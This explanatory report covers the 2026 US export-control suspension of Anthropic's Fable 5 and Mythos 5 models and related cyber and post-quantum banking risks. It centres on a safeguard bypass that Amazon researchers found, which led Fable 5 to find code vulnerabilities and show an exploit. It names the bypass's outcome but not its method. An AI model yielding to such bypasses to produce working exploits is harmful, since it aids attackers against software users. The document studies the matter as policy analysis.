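Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards in the days after its release. They found a bypass that got the model to identify several vulnerabilities in code and show how to exploit one of them. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all the leading AI models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials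 that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of the next day differ. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm, given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. People close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix anything.

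Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. By about 10 pm, Anthropic had cut off access for everyone. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said in an interview that officials' "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

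Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

### What were the government's reasons?

In the order, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get to use the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters. Anthropic said he gave no specifics. Officials, most of them unnamed, later gave reporters further reasons:

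- **The bypass was serious.** Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.
- **Mythos was more dangerous than other models.** An official told Axios that no other model on the market reached its level, and that anything that did would have to go through the administration before release.
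- **Anthropic didn't take the problem seriously.** An executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government, and officials saw Fable 5 as its first test. One accused the company of "recklessness".
- **Trust had already broken down.** Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when asked.

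The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Herrera and Nolan. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

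The best case for the order is that if Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards within two days of launch, a foreign intelligence service could too. Officials couldn't know immediately how extensive the bypass was, and a short suspension would do less harm than a wave of attacks. This would have justified a pause while experts checked, but it's a weaker reason for an 18-day suspension, particularly as Anthropic says the government approved the release knowing that no safeguards were perfect.

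Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the order before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. The order came one day after Jassy's call, so any evaluation of the bypass itself must have been quick, though officials could have studied the model for longer.

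### Did any security experts support the order?

No independent security expert seems to have publicly endorsed the order. The people who took the bypass most seriously were at Amazon and in the government, and they have explained little in public. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

SC Media reports that two security specialists criticised the letter of protest. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security startup Embroidery, said that statements in the letter contradicted each other. He also noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos's cyber abilities even if the government gave way.

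The lack of public support for the order is good evidence of what working defenders thought, but weaker evidence that the order had no merit, because government experts with access to classified information usually can't argue publicly.

### What did the signatories claim?

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the software company Corridor, organised the letter. It was addressed to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and came out on Sunday 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening, but Freifeld gives more than 80 for the same day. Nusca's *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (2026) reported more than 125 by the morning of 16 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 that day.

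When the list had 126 names, it included at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. The best-known names included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

The signatories made five main claims:

1. Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".
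2. The bypass only let people check whether code was secure. Defenders need to do this, and it shouldn't count as an offensive capability.
3. GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 can produce the same results.
4. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, so taking the best tools from defenders is dangerous.
5. Rules for AI should rest on scientific evidence and come from a democratic process. The government should enforce them fairly and transparently, and restrict only what public safety requires.

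They also cited Fable 5's strict filters, which many in the field had mocked the week before, as a sign that Anthropic had taken the risk seriously.

### Are Mythos-class models "not uniquely good"?

This argument is easier to defend for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In Anthropic's launch tests, Opus 4.8 reproduced known flaws nearly as often as Mythos 5 but wrote working Firefox exploits a tenth as often. Those tests didn't include other companies' models, but Schneier mentions a British group that found OpenAI's latest public model as powerful as Mythos.

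Mozilla's experience suggests that a better model has a real advantage even in finding flaws. Its Firefox team found 22 security-sensitive bugs with the help of Opus 4.6 and later 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, according to Stokel-Walker. The better model may not explain the whole difference, since Mozilla may also have searched more thoroughly the second time.

The signatories also complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". This is in tension with their claim that the models were not unique, though both can be true. Defenders lost little if other models are nearly as good, but if the Mythos models are much better, the government had more reason to worry about a bypass. Korman may have had this in mind.

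The cutoff affected most people's security work less than the protest suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and passed most security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. The few Project Glasswing partners that had been given Mythos 5 lost more, because they could no longer use it to check their own systems.

Developers outside the United States had a broader complaint. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, pointed out in *On Fable and Export Controls* that many people who maintain open-source software aren't US citizens. American companies depend on their code, so keeping good tools from these maintainers can make Americans less safe too. Swire made a similar point about power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure in allied countries.

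### What did an outside expert find in the report?

Anthropic shared the research paper behind the dispute with Moussouris and asked for her opinion. She seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it when she wrote Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* in mid-June. The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws.

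In her view, the model had only helped repair code and check that the repair worked, which defenders need it to do every day. She thought Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

She wrote that this was "not a guardrail bypass", but she also told TechCrunch that the method in the paper "is a guardrail bypass technique", according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. The two statements are compatible if she meant that the researchers got around a refusal but obtained only harmless help. Other models often answer such requests without a bypass.

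Stamos told Axios that Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept had alarmed the White House. A proof of concept is code that shows a flaw is real, and it can help both defenders and attackers. He said that only the Mythos versions could go on to build a complete automated attack, and that Amazon wasn't claiming Fable 5 could search something as large as the whole Linux kernel for flaws.

Checking code for flaws can help attackers, who have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, so it goes too far to say that it isn't an offensive capability at all. A better argument is that defenders gain more than attackers when a model finds flaws that other tools could find anyway. Anthropic took roughly this position in July, when it explained that it tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It considers finding easier ones low-risk. However,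 Anthropic published these categories after the dispute, and they put Amazon's finding in the low-risk group.

Moussouris was half right about the fix. The July classifier blocks the reported technique, but it also interferes with ordinary coding.

#### The comparison with the 2013 export controls

Moussouris's June post compared the order with the 2013 Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software". She and the other US negotiators took years to win exemptions for defenders.

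The 2013 Wassenaar rules and the June cutoff were both aimed at attackers but also restricted defenders, and both covered a whole technology instead of particular harmful uses. But the 2013 rules threatened to delay urgent warnings between defenders, which had no substitute, while defenders in June could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. Lutnick also began making exceptions after two weeks, whereas the Wassenaar exemptions took years.

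According to Axios, some officials called Moussouris a "radical Democrat" instead of answering her, although she had helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty programme and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

### Could other models do the same?

In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models reproduced the results in Amazon's report, which supports the signatories on this point. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it needed the government to lift the order. But outsiders with access to the same models and the report could check the result, and Moussouris agreed that other models could find the bugs.

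Attackers had alternatives to the model. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration.

However, Anthropic's result reveals little about how far the bypass could go. Suppose researchers try it on ten easy flaws, and Fable 5 and the weaker models all find all ten. The test would show that these ten answers gave attackers nothing new, but not whether the bypass would also work for a difficult flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. The flaws in Amazon's tests were known or planted, and Anthropic described them as minor and relatively simple.

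Settling the matter would require testing the bypass on tasks where Mythos 5 succeeds and weaker models fail, and no such test seems to be public. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The reporting that claims it exposed all of them gives no technical evidence, and the public details of the tests fit Anthropic's account better.

Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the July update and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers, who work for the body that Kessler said assesses such risks, disagree that Fable 5 was wide open. But CAISI doesn't seem to have published its view, and Anthropic chose what to report from it. Even safeguards that are strong overall can have a serious gap.

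When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he didn't say who had been right. He referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording could mean that the new classifier had removed a danger, but it would also let the government back down without admitting a mistake.

### How much does the model itself matter?

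Schneier signed the letter, but he was more worried about AI than many of its claims suggest. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, he argued that the software around a model, known as the harness, matters as much as the model. A harness for finding vulnerabilities might give the model one file at a time, run the program to test each suspected flaw, and send failed attempts back for another try. This lets a weaker model make up for some of its mistakes by trying repeatedly.

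Schneier cites a company in Prague that used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to match the few Mythos results that outsiders could verify. He also cites a group that combined several cheaper models to match Fable 5's performance. The smart contract tests also suggest the set-up matters a great deal, since AI agents exploited more than half of the recent contracts in one test and none in another that gave them less help.

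On this view, Fable 5 differs from other models mainly in needing less help. A user can give it a difficult goal without building a harness or writing detailed instructions, and the model will look for unexpected ways to reach that goal. Experienced developers had been able to get similar results from other models since 2025.

Schneier concluded that banning one model could provide only a short delay. He expected other leading models to catch up within a few months and open models within a year. The delay might help if governments used it to agree on what to do, but he saw no international body that could make them do so.

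This is a good argument against expecting much from the order, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was harmless. Few criminals can build a sophisticated harness, so a model that works without one could let many more people carry out attacks. Simon Dedic's prediction that attacking smart contracts would take almost no skill also depends on the model working without such a harness.

### Did the order follow clear rules?

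The signatories' strongest complaint is about the process. Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments hadn't reviewed the order and weren't required to.

The legal basis is also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. He didn't explain which military uses he had in mind. Export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights or code. BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

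The government could reply that outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this argument is weak because BIS doesn't normally treat a technology as released just because someone could get access to it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

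Members of Congress raised similar objections. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that limits on exporting advanced AI might sometimes be justified, but only under clear and consistent rules (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department how it distinguished between advanced models, so that other developers could tell whether they might face similar restrictions.

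Kessler did little to clarify this in his testimony. He said the government would probably develop more rules, and pointed to the June executive order as the current framework. That framework is voluntary, but he said companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow it. An AI company could reasonably conclude that it had to take part.

Officials sometimes have to act quickly and in secret when they think an attack is close, but the government could have explained its reasons once the models were offline. In July it still hadn't given a detailed public account.

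Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Later events don't support his claim so far. Anthropic loosened Fable's filters in September and opened Mythos models to verified security professionals in October.

### How would the proposed severity scale work?

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed standard for rating how severe a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the idea resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

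The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
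| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0.

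Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would rate as severe. Today any security scanner detects the flaw, so a bypass that got the same answer would rate CJS-0.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that bypass would also get CJS-0. If it instead opened up Mythos's full abilities, it would score very high on capability gain and breadth. The scale can't establish which account is right, but both sides could have used it to decide what to test, starting with whether the bypass works on tasks that other models can't do.

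It also matters who does the scoring, because a company that rates bypasses of its own model has a reason to rate them low. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed a larger role for the government, with one place to report bypasses and a set process for assessing their severity. It also wanted CAISI and the NSA to meet AI companies every month.

Anthropic lists "general financial or crypto crimes and wallet stealing" among the topics its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover, though it says separate classifiers block some of those topics. The cybersecurity classifiers do block exploit development, which would presumably include writing an exploit for a smart contract.

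Anthropic published the full draft of its scale at the start of July and asked for comments. In late November its page still called the scale an early draft, and no other AI company seems to have announced that it uses the scale. Anthropic also opened a reporting channel at about the time it published the draft, and this channel is already in use for Fable 5. Anyone can submit a cybersecurity bypass without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover bypasses in other areas, such as biology.

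## Is the quantum threat to banks a fair comparison?

About two months before Fable 5 came out, Azimkhon Askarov, co-chief executive of CONCRYT, argued that banks should prepare for AI-driven hacking as they had for quantum computers. He was right that an early joint effort helps. But banks are still years from finishing their quantum preparations, and dealing with software flaws takes a different kind of work.

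The two threats have also become more similar since he wrote. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

### What did Askarov argue?

Askarov made his case in *Finance survived the quantum threat by preparing early*, a guest column for TechRadar Pro. It must date from April 2026, because he writes that the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank took place "this month" and discusses Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented on 7 April. The column is therefore about that restricted model and isn't a reaction to Fable 5.

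His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model that finds and combines flaws at machine speed gives defenders less time and lets less skilled people attack.
2. Banks run a lot of old software that was safe partly because attacking it cost so much. That protection is weakening.
3. Finance has handled a threat like this before. It began preparing for quantum computers years before anyone could build a large one.
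4. The same kind of joint effort would work against AI-driven hacking, but the time available is "measured in months and quarters, not decades".

The second step is close to what Simon Dedic said about small crypto projects in June.

Askarov's main example of early preparation is Project Leap. The Bank for International Settlements ran it with the Banque de France and the Deutsche Bundesbank to test whether central banks could protect their communications with post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. The Bank of Italy and the payment companies Swift and Nexi joined a later phase, which tested the new signatures in a working payment system. The participants published their findings so that others could follow. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first finished post-quantum standards,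 which gave everyone the same algorithms to adopt.

He recommends three changes:

- Look for and fix vulnerabilities continuously with the help of AI, instead of once a quarter.
- Check the security of AI companies and the platforms that host their models, as well as that of ordinary software suppliers.
- Test defences against simulated attackers who have the best AI models.

Before October, when Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to more professional testers, most banks would have struggled to use one to follow the last recommendation. The June shutdown also exposed a supplier risk that Askarov didn't mention, since a bank that had built its defences around Fable 5 would have lost the model overnight.

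### How would a quantum computer break encryption?

The old problem is that quantum computers could break the public-key encryption that banks and websites use now. Askarov calls this problem "quantum cryptography", but that is the name of a method for protecting messages.

In public-key encryption, a bank publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In the widely used RSA system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private key. The bank can easily multiply the primes, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover them from a 600-digit product with any publicly known method.

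In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it. The number 15 shows how the method works:

1. Take a number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat.
2. The pattern has a length of 4. Halve that, and raise 7 to the resulting power: 7² = 49.
3. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.
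4. These are the two primes, since 3 × 5 = 15.

For a 600-digit number, the pattern is so long that an ordinary computer could never find where it repeats. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many powers at once and make the wrong answers cancel out, which reveals the pattern's length. Any laptop can easily do the remaining steps.

A variant of Shor's method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system. Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key, lack the pattern this method exploits and would resist quantum attacks much better.

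Running the method on real keys would take a far larger and more reliable quantum computer than any that exists today. Such a machine is probably years away, according to *Quantum Technology for Securing Financial Messaging*, by the quantum industry group QED-C.

### When is a bank's data at risk?

Attackers can copy encrypted messages now and wait for a machine that can read them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the NSA says adversaries are already doing this.

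The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until a machine can break the old encryption. Data is at risk if

x + y > z.

*Quantum ready in the financial sector*, by the security consultancy HALOCK, says people often use Mosca's test to explain how soon an organisation needs to act. In the test, the organisation sends its last message with the old encryption y years from now, and that message must stay secret for x years after that. If a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives before then, an attacker who kept a copy can read the message while it still matters.

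Suppose a quantum computer able to break today's encryption arrives at the end of 2034, eight years from now. Experts put the chance of one by 2034 at up to 34%, according to American Banker's *Citi*, so this case is pessimistic but plausible. The table gives x + y for three kinds of data and two finishing dates.

| Data | Must stay secret for | Bank finishes in 2031 (y = 5) | Bank finishes in 2035 (y = 9) |
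| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-time login code | under a day | 5 years, safe | 9 years, at risk |
| Number of a card that expires in two years | 2 years | 7 years, safe | 11 years, at risk |
| Mortgage file | 25 years | 30 years, at risk | 34 years, at risk |

Finishing the switch to new encryption four years earlier protects the login code and the card number. With the later date, attackers would have a quantum computer for a year while the bank still used the old encryption.

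The mortgage file fails either way because it stays sensitive for 25 years, which is more than eight. A copy taken today would still be sensitive in 2034 even if the bank replaced all its encryption tomorrow. Replacing the encryption early would protect only files sent afterwards.

A quantum computer could also forge digital signatures, which banks use to prove that a payment instruction is genuine. A forged signature works only while others still trust the old keys, so x is close to zero and the risk is much like that of the login code.

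### Did finance survive the quantum threat?

Saying that banks have "survived" the quantum threat is too strong. No quantum computer has yet attacked a bank's encryption, so nobody knows how well the defences would work. Most of that encryption also still has to be replaced.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to plan by 2028, upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) explains why this takes so long. A bank must find every place it uses encryption, including in its suppliers' products, and coordinate the changes with every institution it exchanges data with, without interrupting its services.

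Several accounts from 2026 suggest that many banks were at an early stage:

- Gangwar, Mantri and Sarkar, in *Post-Quantum Cyber Security Considerations for Financial and Banking Industry*, surveyed 118 security and technology chiefs in India's financial sector. Readiness averaged 2.4 out of 5.
- In June, Chambers, in *Why post-quantum encryption should be treated as critical infrastructure*, described two camps in finance, one that treats the threat as real and another that is still waiting for proof. Chambers runs Sitehop, an encryption company, and so gains if banks hurry.
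- In May, the G7 countries' central banks were still publishing advice on how to prepare, in G7 Central Bank Quantum Technologies Working Group's *Preparing for Quantum Technologies* (2026).
- In September, Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argued that the hardest deadline for American banks came from Swift and foreign supervisors instead of Washington.

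Target dates vary widely. The next table draws on *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), American Banker's *Why banks must treat quantum threats as a present risk*, and the organisations' own announcements.

| Whose systems | Target |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, previously 2035 |
| US national security systems | 2031 |
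| UK organisations | 2031 for priority systems, 2035 for the rest |

Project Leap was a valuable trial that showed the new algorithms can work in a payment system, but installing them across thousands of banks is a much bigger job. Askarov's example therefore shows that finance can start early and cooperate, but not yet that this is enough.

### How do the two threats differ?

Defenders have known since 1994 which encryption quantum computers would break, and they now have standard replacements. Switching is a huge job, but a bank can list the systems it has to change and work through them.

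Nobody can make such a list for software flaws. Mythos Preview found old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and each needed its own patch, which did nothing to fix other flaws. A bank also adds new code all the time, so it never finishes patching. The commentator globaltechresearch writes in *The Mythos and the Quantum moments (Part 2/2)* that "Mythos breaks code", while quantum computers will break the mathematics underneath.

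Project Leap's openness is also hard to copy. Its members could publish what they learned because knowing how a good encryption algorithm works doesn't help anyone break it. A list of unpatched flaws in banking software would help thieves, so defenders have to share flaws in confidence until a patch is ready, as they did in Project Glasswing. A small bank outside the programme benefits only if it runs software that a member has fixed.

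The AI problem is easier in one way, because the same model that finds a flaw can help write the patch, whereas a quantum computer doesn't help a bank replace its encryption. Askarov similarly calls defensive use of these models perhaps the sector's best opportunity in a decade. But anyone with a credit card can use a capable AI model, while the first powerful quantum computers will probably be so expensive that only a few governments and companies have one.

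Other organisations have since backed his estimate of the time available. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of those companies sell AI or security products, so they profit from urgency. But Askarov had expected similar abilities to become more widely available over the next year, and Anthropic put a filtered Mythos-class model on general sale within about two months. These estimates cover how soon attackers will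 have better tools, not how quickly they exploit each newly found flaw.

Some of the quantum work also helps with the AI problem. A bank that has listed its systems and suppliers to find old encryption can use the same list to see where it runs a vulnerable program. Jaime Gómez García compares replacing encryption to patching in *Prep for Quantum Like It's Basic Cyber Hygiene*, from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information on threats. He says that fifteen years ago firms patched only when they had to, but now they do it routinely, and he expects replacing encryption to become routine too. That would make the quantum problem more like the AI one, because both would need continual upkeep.

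### What did financial authorities do about AI models?

According to Askarov, senior officials at the April meetings treated AI-driven hacking as a current risk to financial stability. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told CBS News that the world lacked the tools to protect the international monetary system against cyber risks on this scale, and that the risks had been growing exponentially.

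The US Treasury heard Amazon's warning about the Fable 5 bypass in June, but the order that followed came from the Commerce Department and set no rules for banks.

The Bank of England came closest to the joint effort that Askarov wanted. In its November Financial Stability Report, it set out plans for a Systemic Resilience Council, which brings regulators together with senior people from banks and the companies that run financial infrastructure. The council first met on 2 December. Two people briefed on the discussions told Reuters that the Bank had urged lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible, according to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026). On 30 November, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reported that the Bank had given a similar message at an industry roundtable.

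Katharine Braddick heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. She told Parliament on 1 December that recent cryptographic research worried regulators, and she urged firms to make contingency plans. The Bank has said the most important institutions should try to move faster than the national timetable, but hasn't announced a new deadline.

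Other authorities had done less in public. On 4 December, Sexton (2026) was still asking in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data* whether the US Federal Reserve would echo the warnings from abroad. The Jerusalem Post also reported an official's warning that global finance watchdogs were struggling to limit cyber risks (*Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*).

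Georgieva's April warning had been about cyber risk in general, but by December the most specific advice to banks was about encryption. The authorities changed their emphasis because AI models had started to find weaknesses in cryptography too.

### What did AI models find in cryptography?

The first public results came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find two attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was still being considered as a standard. The other worked on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

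The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to check, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone could try the code. The AES result was harder to verify. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also argues that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at breaking new algorithms, because the world is just now choosing and installing them. A weak algorithm is much easier to discard before banks depend on it.

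On 30 November Anthropic published further research, on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that Anthropic saw no practical way to break either standard but had become "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The NCSC also concluded that the work posed no practical threat, because an attack would need too much computing power.

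Two days later, the NSA told the owners of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other government cyber offices, it said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and didn't name the affected algorithms.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the findings and gave a few more details:

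- Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately.
- The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with the lattice papers.
- The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods.
- They are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

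The rest is informed guesswork, collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that somebody may have found an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken when an attack clearly beats its intended security, even if the attack would still be far too slow to use.

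Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly. The companies' plans suggest they take the matter seriously. Both had expected to replace their encryption several years from now but now aim to finish by mid-2027.

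### Does the December news help or hurt the comparison?

The findings make the two threats harder to separate, since AI models now find weaknesses in mathematics as well as in code. Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

They also change Mosca's test, because z no longer has to be the time until a quantum computer arrives. Suppose somebody turned one of the undisclosed weaknesses into a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers by the end of 2029. Then z would be three, and even a bank that finished in 2031 would leave its login codes exposed for two years. Nobody has publicly predicted such a date, but a bank can no longer plan only around progress in quantum hardware.

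Askarov's comparison fits this kind of AI threat better than he could have known in April. The new standards use different mathematics, so a bank that replaces its encryption because of quantum computers also protects itself against the weaknesses AI has found in the old systems. Replacing the encryption does not fix flaws in the bank's other software, which were Askarov's subject.

The lattice research suggests that the new algorithms might one day need replacing too. The NCSC therefore recommends cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that their owners can swap algorithms without a redesign.

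Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems. He compares it with the year 2000 date problem, when companies had years to plan and test their fixes. He also points out that experts who know the details can't discuss them, so everyone else has to plan without knowing what is weak. Banks could, by contrast, read the results of Project Leap.

Cryptocurrency could face a harder version of the same problem. Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets sign transfers with elliptic-curve cryptography, so Prince's advice would cover them, although they use a different curve from P-256. A bank can issue new keys to its customers and can often reverse a forged payment. A blockchain's users first have to agree on a new kind of signature, and then owners have to switch their wallets to it, which anyone who has lost a key can't do. The hardware wallets that crypto founders recommended in June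 wouldn't help either, because the attacker would calculate the private key from public information without touching the device.

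## How long do defenders have before a flaw is attacked?

Defenders may now have less than a day between the release of a fix and the first working exploit. In October 2026, attackers targeted two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, four days before a fix came out. When Askarov said banks had "months and quarters" to prepare, he meant the time before attackers got better tools. Attackers who have those tools need much less time to exploit each new flaw.

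AI has made finding flaws and writing exploits much faster, but fixing flaws and installing the fixes still depend mostly on people and their schedules.

### Where does the time go?

A flaw usually goes through five stages before users are safe:

1. **Discovery.** Somebody finds the flaw. AI speeds this up for attackers and defenders alike.
2. **Report.** The finder checks that the flaw is real and tells the software's maintainers in private. The checking still takes skilled people.
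3. **Fix.** The maintainers write and test a patch. In open-source projects they are often volunteers.
4. **Release.** The maintainers send out the patch in an update. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month.
5. **Installation.** Users install the update. A company may test it first and then wait for a time when it can restart its machines.

An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and a patch makes the flaw easier to find. Anyone can compare the program before and after the patch, and the changes usually point to the flaw. Finders normally keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, but a skilled attacker may learn enough from the patch to exploit the flaw before then.

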